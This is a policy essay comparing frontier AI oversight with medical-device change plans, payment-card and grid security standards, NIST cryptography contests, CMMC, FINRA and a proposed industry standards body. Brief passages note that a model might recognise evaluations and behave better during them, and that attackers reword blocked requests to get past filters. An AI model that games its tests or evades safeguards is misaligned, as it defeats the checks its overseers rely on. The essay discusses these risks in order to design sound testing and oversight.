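Few companies have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found them in only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share among devices authorised in 2024, 28 of 168 (16.7%). The two studies used different samples, but in both the great majority of devices had no plan, and nobody has established why.

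Ordinary review would be too slow for frontier models that change monthly. Even at the 112-day target, a developer would have three newer versions ready before it got a decision on the first. A regulator could approve a plan for some of these changes in advance. After the government withdrew Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic trained a new filter to block one technique for getting around its safeguards. A plan could allow such retraining if each new filter still stopped a set share of test attacks and did not block too many harmless requests.

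A change control plan would be harder to write for a new and more capable AI model. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general recommended only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Fibresolve has one use, and doctors can check its answers against a patient's diagnosis. A general-purpose model has no such narrow use, and its developer may not know what it can do until after training. Europe faces a milder form of this problem with a proposed reform of its device law that would allow change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee their changes when they apply.

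A regulator could instead approve limits on test results. A developer might release monthly updates without a full review as long as each version scored below fixed limits on tests for hacking and biological weapons. Any version that exceeded a limit would need a full review. This would leave the developer free to change the model in ways nobody had predicted. It would also rely heavily on the tests, which a model might learn to recognise or a developer might run with too little effort. The regulator would therefore need to run some of the tests itself, and to be able to replace ineffective ones without waiting for the developer to apply again.

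## What do cybersecurity standards show?

Cybersecurity standards tell organisations how to protect computers and data from attackers, who study defences and adapt to them. Attackers can read a published standard as easily as defenders can. People who misuse frontier AI behave in much the same way, which makes cybersecurity a closer analogy than medical devices or cars. A lung disease doesn't change its appearance to fool diagnostic software, and pedestrians don't study a driverless car's code to learn when it will fail to brake.

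Adaptation changes what a test result means. A car that brakes correctly in 99% of emergencies fails in 1%. If a filter on an AI model blocks 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If the attempts were independent, 300 of them would give about a 95% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may well ban the account before the 300th, but attackers also learn from their failures and tell each other what worked. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would be adapting too, which ordinary software doesn't do unless somebody programs it to.

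### The card companies' standard

In 2006 five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council. It maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 main requirements for businesses that handle card data. The card companies enforce the standard through contracts. The council does not certify or enforce compliance, as eWeek pointed out after an early breach. The card companies can fine the bank that processes a merchant's payments, and the bank usually passes the fine on to the merchant. Large merchants generally need a yearly assessment, often from an outside firm that they choose and pay.

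Card companies can enforce a private security standard without a law, because few shops can afford to stop taking cards. A cloud provider could put similar pressure on an AI developer by refusing to rent it computing power. However, the biggest cloud providers also build frontier models or own shares in companies that do.

Even with this pressure, many businesses do not stay compliant with the standard. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, tracks how many organisations meet every requirement at an interim check between annual assessments. Early in the 2010s, 7.5% passed, according to Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that the share rose to 55.4% in 2016 but fell to 27.9% in 2019.

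Some companies also lost data soon after passing an assessment. Thieves were inside the network of Hannaford, an American supermarket chain, from 7 December 2007 to 10 March 2008 and exposed 4.2 million card numbers. *Hannaford Bros. Was in Compliance with PCI When Hacked* reports the company's statement that it had been recertified in February 2008, so an assessor approved its security during the break-in. Target passed an assessment in September 2013, weeks before malware began collecting its customers' card data. Target's assessor had passed at least six other companies that later suffered breaches, but that may be an ordinary record for a firm that had performed thousands of assessments.

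In 2010 Verizon found that 21% of breached organisations subject to the standard had passed their last annual assessment (Digital Transactions). Yet in 2017 it reported that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant when breached. Both findings can be true, because a company can pass its assessment and later let its defences slip. But investigators who know how the thieves got in also know where to look for a broken requirement. Bob Russo, then head of the council, said he had not seen a breach "where the merchant was compliant", according to Electronic Payments International's *The largest identity theft incident in US*. If every breach counts as a failure to comply, no breach can show that the standard is inadequate. An AI developer could defend its safety framework the same way after an accident.

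A better test would compare breach rates at compliant and non-compliant companies of similar size and attractiveness to thieves. Verizon's figures suggest that compliance helps, but companies that follow all 12 requirements are probably more careful in other ways too.

The card companies also wrote the standard mainly for others to follow. In 2007 the National Retail Federation, which represents American shops, asked the card companies to stop making retailers keep card numbers to settle disputes. That change would have left fewer numbers in shops for thieves to steal. Authors who pay little of the cost of compliance can set strict rules at little expense to themselves, but they may overlook changes to their own products that would protect people more cheaply.

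### A voluntary framework that few agencies measured

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, such as power and banking. NIST held workshops with industry and published the framework a year later. The framework groups security work into a few functions, such as protecting systems and detecting attacks, and lets each organisation decide how thoroughly to carry them out. NIST has since written its voluntary AI guidance in a similar style.

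A year is fast for a document that covers so many industries. The government has found it much harder to learn who uses the framework. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) that, eight years after NIST published the framework, the responsible federal agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The other 13 may also have used it, but the agencies didn't know how widely.

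Evidence that the framework reduces harm is weaker still. For a 2020 review, GAO interviewed 12 organisations from six sectors about how they used the framework and what had improved. Such interviews can reveal useful practices, but not whether users suffer fewer successful attacks. GAO asked nine agencies to collect and report information on improvements. It had already found in *Promotion of Cybersecurity Framework* that the Department of Homeland Security was not measuring whether its efforts to promote the framework worked.

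Some organisations lacked the money or skills to adopt the framework, while others had competing priorities or other rules to follow. These obstacles persisted in 2022, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO report calls for critical infrastructure agencies to assess adoption of cybersecurity*. Agencies had also not implemented nearly 50 of the roughly 80 recommendations on infrastructure cybersecurity that GAO had made since 2010.

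The framework may still have prevented many attacks, since prevented attacks leave little trace. To find out whether a voluntary AI standard works, officials should decide what to count before they publish it and collect the same figures from companies that don't adopt it.

### A random number generator with a possible back door

The capture cases so far have mostly involved companies. Dual_EC_DRBG is the best-known case in which the suspected culprit was a government agency.

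Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers make these keys with random number generators. One such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but working backwards to find the number is normally infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step, it outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ and uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

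Whoever chose P and Q could know a number d such that P = dQ, which would give them a back door invisible to anyone who doesn't know d. They could take an output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part of the coordinate, and recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number. They could then predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys.

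NIST and the NSA wrote two standards on random number generation together, and the NSA supplied the Dual EC DRBG algorithm, according to slides by NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2014), *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*. The algorithm passed through several formal processes. ISO included it in an international standard, and NIST published its own standard in 2006, even though researchers had already shown that the algorithm's output was slightly biased. It was also much slower than the alternatives.

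In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, showed publicly that whoever chose the points could have a back door. NIST kept the algorithm. Users could generate their own points, but they needed the original ones to get government validation, which discouraged anyone selling to the government from taking the safer option. In 2013 news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had inserted a back door. NIST then told people to stop using the algorithm and later removed it from the standard.

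Richard George, who worked as a cryptographer at the NSA for 41 years, denies that the agency ever tried to put a back door in a NIST algorithm. He told Physics World, in *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*, that the points were randomly generated. Nobody has published the number d, so the public evidence isn't quite conclusive. But users should not have had to take the NSA's word for it. The designers could have derived the points from a published seed by a fixed procedure, so that outsiders could check that nobody had picked them to fit a known d.

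NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside advisory group, reviewed the episode in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, the committee found that NIST had too little expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much. The advisers recommended more technical staff, more involvement from outside cryptographers and a clearer relationship with the NSA. Kelsey (2015) explained that NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it independently. In 2016 NIST adopted a published process for developing cryptographic standards, with commitments to openness and technical merit.

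Formal procedure gave little protection here because most participants could not check the mathematics, and NIST discounted the warnings of those who could. The NSA also had conflicting aims, since it protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. It now has a similar conflict over frontier AI, because its director decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers, while the agency may want a model's hacking abilities for its own use. There is no public evidence that the NSA has distorted its classified benchmark.

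### Letting outsiders attack the draft

NIST already had a more open way to choose encryption algorithms. In 1997 it invited cryptographers around the world to propose a new encryption standard. Fifteen designs entered the contest, and rival teams spent years looking for weaknesses in each other's work. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000 and published the final standard in 2001.

NIST used a similar process to find algorithms that could withstand quantum computers. It opened the contest in 2016 and received 82 submissions, according to a post on Intel's community site by Quijano-Nguyen and a co-author. NIST published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. Its *PQC Standardization Process* lists another standard in development and an additional algorithm, HQC, that NIST selected in March 2025.

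The contest caught failures that a committee vote might have missed. In July 2022, after about five years of public scrutiny, NIST advanced an algorithm called SIKE to a fourth round of review. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered its secret keys on a single ordinary computer, as *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Timeline* recounts. A shorter process might have made SIKE a standard, and companies would have started to rely on it before the attack was published.

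Outsiders had good reasons to look for flaws in the candidates, because breaking a well-known one makes a cryptographer's reputation and everyone can verify the result. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) ask why NIST is still a successful international supplier of cryptographic standards despite the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. Its open competitions are probably a large part of the answer, because users abroad don't have to trust the American government if their own experts can attack the designs.

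The obvious drawback of a contest is that it takes years. NIST could spend eight years on the first post-quantum standards because it started well before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to break existing public-key cryptography, but frontier developers release new models within months. A contest would therefore suit the slow-changing parts of a standard, such as the method for measuring how well a filter resists attack, better than the tests for one generation of models.

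AI safety also lacks such a clear definition of success. An attacker who recovers a secret key has broken the algorithm, but experts may disagree about whether a model's answer helps someone build a weapon. Publishing an attack on a model that is already in use could also help criminals. A contest might need to give trusted outsiders access to a model before release and delay publication of any attack until the developer has fixed the problem. This would be less open, but outsiders could still look for the developer's mistakes.

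### The power grid's industry drafters

A 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later, Congress created a system of mandatory reliability standards for the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes the standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

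A new or revised NERC standard starts with a request, which can come from a company, NERC's own staff or FERC. A drafting team made up mostly of industry experts writes the text and publishes it for comment. Utilities, large electricity users and other groups then vote, with votes weighted to limit any one group's influence. A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority. If it passes, NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC, the regulator, which can approve it or send it back with reasons. FERC can also order NERC to address a subject, but cannot write the text itself.

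FERC does use these powers. It has approved cybersecurity standards while remanding revisions on transmission monitoring, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Final CIP 5 Standards Remands Tx Monitoring Revisions*. In January 2023 it ordered NERC to require utilities to monitor their internal networks for intruders who had got past the outer defences. It approved the resulting standard almost two and a half years later, in June 2025, and directed NERC to revise it further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025).

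A less urgent update took much longer. NERC wanted to adapt its standards to virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several virtual computers. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the later dates in this sequence:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| NERC opens the drafting project | 2016 |
| NERC asks FERC for approval | July 2024 |
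| NERC supplements its request | May 2025 |
| FERC approves 11 standards | 19 March 2026 |
| New standards take effect | 1 April 2028 |

Part of the two-year wait at the end is reasonable because utilities need time to change equipment without causing blackouts. But NERC took about eight years to draft a response to a technology that was already common when drafting began. Its approach would be far too slow for detailed tests of frontier models.

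Utilities help draft and vote on rules that cost them money, which creates a clear risk of capture. Yet NERC has also proposed stricter rules, including tightened requirements for smaller facilities that FERC approved in March 2026. NERC proposed these because a coordinated attack on many smaller facilities could do much more damage than an attack on one, according to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). The industry may accept such rules partly because it expects FERC to order them anyway.

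Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. California's SB 53 also has a $1 million maximum, but it doesn't multiply by the day. In 2019 NERC proposed a $10 million penalty for 127 security violations by a utility it did not name, which journalists identified as Duke Energy. Keeping the name secret may have denied attackers a useful clue, but it also made it harder for customers to hold the utility to account.

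### From self-attestation to outside assessors

The Pentagon has tried to replace defence contractors' self-assessments of their cybersecurity with outside checks. Many contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information and must protect it according to a NIST standard, SP 800-171. For years, most assessed themselves and reported a score to the government.

Some contractors reported false scores. MORSE Corp agreed to pay $4.6 million, and Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000, to settle allegations about their cybersecurity (Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*). The Justice Department said MORSE had reported a score of 104 out of 110, but a consultant later put the true score at minus 142. Legal penalties for false statements matter, but a company may handle sensitive information for years before investigators discover that it made one.

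In 2020, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have required outside assessments before companies could win certain contracts. A review the next year cut the number of security levels from five to three and expanded the use of self-assessment, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. The first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began in November 2025. Outside certification was due to follow on 10 November 2026.

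Four months before that date, the Pentagon suspended the second phase. Its official account, War Department (2026), attributes this to the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The Pentagon had estimated that about 76,000 companies would eventually need certificates, which generally last three years. That is roughly 25,000 assessments a year, or about 275 for each organisation, more than one every working day. The phased schedule would have spread out the first assessments, but the assessment industry still needed to grow a great deal.

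The cost argument is less clear. The US Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). But Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* cites internal summaries of 997 responses to the Pentagon, in which contractors also named software licences, specialised systems and documentation as major expenses. Companies already had to meet many of the underlying security requirements, so some of these costs would remain without outside assessments. Regulators who want audits of AI developers should likewise separate the cost of the audit from the cost of the safety measures it checks.

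The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the Pentagon that self-assessment had already failed and that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the false scores partly support it.

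While the suspension lasts, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and evaluations by government staff. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, also wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, partly because of advanced AI threats. That is sensible, since a three-year certificate is little evidence of defences against a technique that hackers invented last month. But someone also has to be able to check continuous monitoring. By the end of October, the reform task force had discussed restarting outside assessments in a narrower form but had not set a new deadline.

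### The Cyber Resilience Act's timetable

The EU has taken a different approach with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, including routers and software. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, and it entered into force on 10 December 2024. Most requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

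Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, companies must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that hackers are exploiting one of their products. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on the act in July, a few weeks before this duty began (Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). Reporting could start 15 months before most other requirements because companies don't need a finished technical standard to report that a product is being exploited. AI developers don't need to wait for agreed tests to report incidents either.

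Work on the standards is running close to the deadline. *Where the CRA stands today*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that the first two, on vocabulary and general principles, passed a formal vote on 1 October 2026, but that a standard on handling vulnerabilities was still a draft in November. The EU had not yet cited any of the standards in its Official Journal, so following them did not create a presumption of compliance.

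In August, ERP Today's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reported that the European telecommunications standards body ETSI had submitted for approval 17 final drafts of more detailed standards for particular types of product. Manufacturers can start work from the drafts and the act, but those that wait until every standard is final may have only months to redesign their products.

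## Could private bodies supervised by government set the standards?

An industry funds a self-regulatory organisation to write and enforce rules for its members, often under a public agency's supervision. American electricity companies, for example, draft and vote on their own grid security rules, and a federal regulator decides whether to approve them. Stockbrokers have worked under a similar arrangement since the 1930s, and in July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed one for frontier AI. Other proposals would let several private bodies compete to check developers, while the government decides which bodies may operate and what results they must achieve.

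### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that oversees roughly 3,300 American brokerage firms. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, resolves disputes and watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, all funded by members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities for the public, so a firm that dislikes a FINRA rule can't leave and stay in business.

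Public members of FINRA's board must outnumber those from industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry members, and small firms choose three of them, so the big banks can't fill all seven seats.

When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC publishes the draft for comment and normally has 45 days to decide, or up to 240 if it opens formal proceedings. Even including the time FINRA spends drafting, the process is usually much quicker than the six years a European standard takes. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, a power the energy regulator lacks over grid standards.

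FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar a person from the industry for life. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In its largest penalty, in 2021, FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigators, so it may be quick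 to find fault, but zero is still surprisingly low.

The best data come from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), a study of American financial advisers. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those who did were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA evidently lets many known offenders keep working in the industry. But the study was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and nobody publishes anything comparable about AI developers.

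FINRA, a private body supervised by the SEC, missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, although his brokerage was a member. A purely public regulator might not have done better, since the SEC itself received six serious complaints about the fraud over 16 years and failed to uncover it.

### The proposal from Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a federally overseen standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire excellent researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

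The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards and signs of deception. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

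Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", any frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

The plan's quarterly updates would nearly keep pace with the models, and industry money would make it easier to match developers' salaries, which the government struggles to do. A private body might also be more stable than CAISI, the government's own tester. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. A private board could make its own appointments without White House approval.

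Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Companies may support a rule because it is good, but also because they prefer it to something stricter. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release.

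The weakest part of the plan is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis gives no date and does not say who would judge whether the tests had proved effective. If a board paid for by the developers made that decision, the developers would have some influence over when their own obligations began. Yoshua Bengio told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and independent audits.

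Kahn also points out that a rule about deployment in the American market would not cover a model that a foreign government builds for its own military, and would do little about a model whose weights people can download from a server abroad.

### How the White House plan stalled

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Claims Journal's reprint of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which called for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. It would have given developers more certainty after the episodes with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting standards. The plan's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

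Other technology executives then objected. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information. The White House set aside an executive order it had drafted and told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

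An executive order might not have been enough anyway. The SEC's power to supervise self-regulatory bodies covers securities, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before an AI body could make developers join. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress in September as still at an impasse on AI.

Such a law would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts let a private body help regulate others only if a public agency keeps real control over it. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business at once. An AI standards body's decision to block a release would probably need a similarly quick public review.

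The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems cannot detect the risks of highly capable models or judge whether the labs' safeguards are adequate (paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). If he is right, the government would struggle to supervise a private standards body properly, because supervision requires much of the same expertise that people want the private body to supply. The SEC, for example, can tell whether a rule on brokers' commissions is reasonable, but it has no staff who could assess a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

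### A standards body without a supervisor

The three companies went ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. By 6 December the companies had not announced a launch.

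SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The group was considering well-known people to lead SAFA, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

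Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what powers of enforcement it would have. The plan borrows FINRA's name as a model, but so far it lacks most of what makes FINRA a regulator:

| | FINRA | Proposal by Hassabis | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Developers of models above set benchmarks, voluntarily at first | Three founders; other membership undecided |
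| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government, agency not named | None |
| Who approves rules | SEC | Not specified | Not specified |
| Penalty for breaking rules | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no release in the US | Not specified |

SAFA could still be useful. The White House accord calls for outside auditors, and the companies later agreed to hire them by 31 December. These promises are voluntary, and the accord does not define who is qualified or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She suggests that an audit firm might help design a company's safeguards and then approve them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its audit. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but both examples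 are plausible.

If SAFA certified auditors, it could set minimum qualifications and require them to disclose business ties. But then three of the largest customers for AI audits would decide who may audit them. They could avoid this by giving the decision to a committee with no developers on it. Timing is also a problem, because the companies plan to choose their auditors before SAFA is likely to have certified any.

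### Rivals, secrets and foreign governments

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but questioned who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interests, and it came last in SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks. Still, his question is fair, because a test costing a few million dollars is trivial for Google but could be a serious burden for a smaller company.

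The working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. This would spare them a burden at first, but the three founders would settle the first version of the rules without them, and early rules tend to last. Hassabis suggested seats for open-source representatives on the board of his proposed body, a simple way to reduce this problem.

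The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* gives the fullest list of design problems. Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, former senior AI officials at the NSA and NIST, wrote it with Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy at the council. They think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer but worry about its independence. They warn that even a majority of public board members may not be enough, because those members' interests can shift over time until the board no longer puts the public first.

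They also point out that FINRA has never produced findings that were national security assets in themselves. A body with early access to every frontier model would produce them constantly, and foreign spies would try very hard to get in. If it worked too closely with the intelligence agencies, it could become a branch of them without the usual protections. If it kept too much distance, it might leave dangerous capabilities unexamined, and the United States could learn about them first from an adversary.

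Secrecy makes it harder to earn trust abroad. The three authors expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies. Kahn is a little more hopeful, since many countries rely in practice on the FDA's drug decisions. However, the FDA is a public agency that reports to an elected government, and drug companies publish many of their trial results. An ally would have less reason to rely on SAFA's account of a test the ally could not see.

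The main remedy in the Council on Foreign Relations proposal is to restrict what industry money can fund. Companies that build AI would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, but not for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". A separate organisation would carry out the evaluations. This seems sensible. It is also fairly cheap for the public, because paying people to write definitions costs much less than buying computing power for tests. But whoever builds the testing tools will still have some influence over the definitions, since it is hard to write a requirement that no available tool can measure.

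Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, would limit the role of such bodies further. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that these bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight.

### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who write rules together can also break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Courts usually accept technical standards because buyers benefit from them, but they look closely at who controlled the process. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court held that the steel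 pipe makers could be liable. SAFA's founders could face a similar claim if, without a good technical reason, they wrote a test that open-weight models could not pass.

Companies can't justify every agreement that restricts competition by saying it improves safety. A society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An agreement to test models for biological risks would probably survive a legal challenge, since the developers would still compete on everything else. An agreement to delay releases or slow down research is much riskier legally, because it looks like a deal to limit output.

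Government supervision can make otherwise illegal coordination between competitors lawful. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stockbrokers to fix their commissions, which would normally be plainly illegal, because the SEC had the power to review them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court had refused the exchange immunity for cutting off two Texas dealers' telephone lines to its members without a hearing, because the SEC could not review that decision. Hassabis wants the body he proposes to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger is serious enough. That might well be legal with a statute and an active supervisor, but three competitors who agreed to it on their own would be taking a serious antitrust risk.

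On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies actually agreed, because similar public statements aren't enough. The companies can also argue that they were asking the government to act, which antitrust law generally protects. That argument would be weaker for plans to create a private standards body.

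Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published experts' answers on this question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but it would not give much protection to an agreed slowdown, because it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

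Under a 2004 law, if a standards body is open and balanced and notifies the authorities of its work, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from it instead of three times as much. The law does not protect the companies that take part, but it would still give SAFA a financial reason to let its critics in.

### Letting private regulators compete

A single standards body has little reason to improve, since nobody can replace it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments require developers to buy regulation from private companies. Governments would license several of these companies so that they compete.

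The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars. Each private regulator would work out its own way of keeping its clients below that rate. One might inspect the software, while another might monitor the cars continuously. A carmaker would have to choose a licensed regulator and obey it. The government would watch the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients crashed too often. Competition should reward whichever method achieves the required safety at the lowest cost, and officials would not need to identify that method in advance.

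In 2025 Dean Ball, who soon afterwards worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, proposed that a government commission license private bodies to certify frontier AI developers. Participation would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing a model, but would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceived its certifier. The commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

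Ball's scheme doesn't need the power to compel anyone, which makes it attractive while Congress is divided. But developers will accept strict certification only if they are afraid of being sued. Companies may not bother if victims of misuse rarely win in court, because certification's protection from lawsuits would then be worth little. If victims often win, companies will want the protection, and people with good claims will lose the ability to sue. The public gives up less than it seems in the largest disasters, because no developer could pay for the damage anyway. The losses fall mainly on victims of medium-sized harms, such as a business that loses $5 million to a criminal using a certified model.

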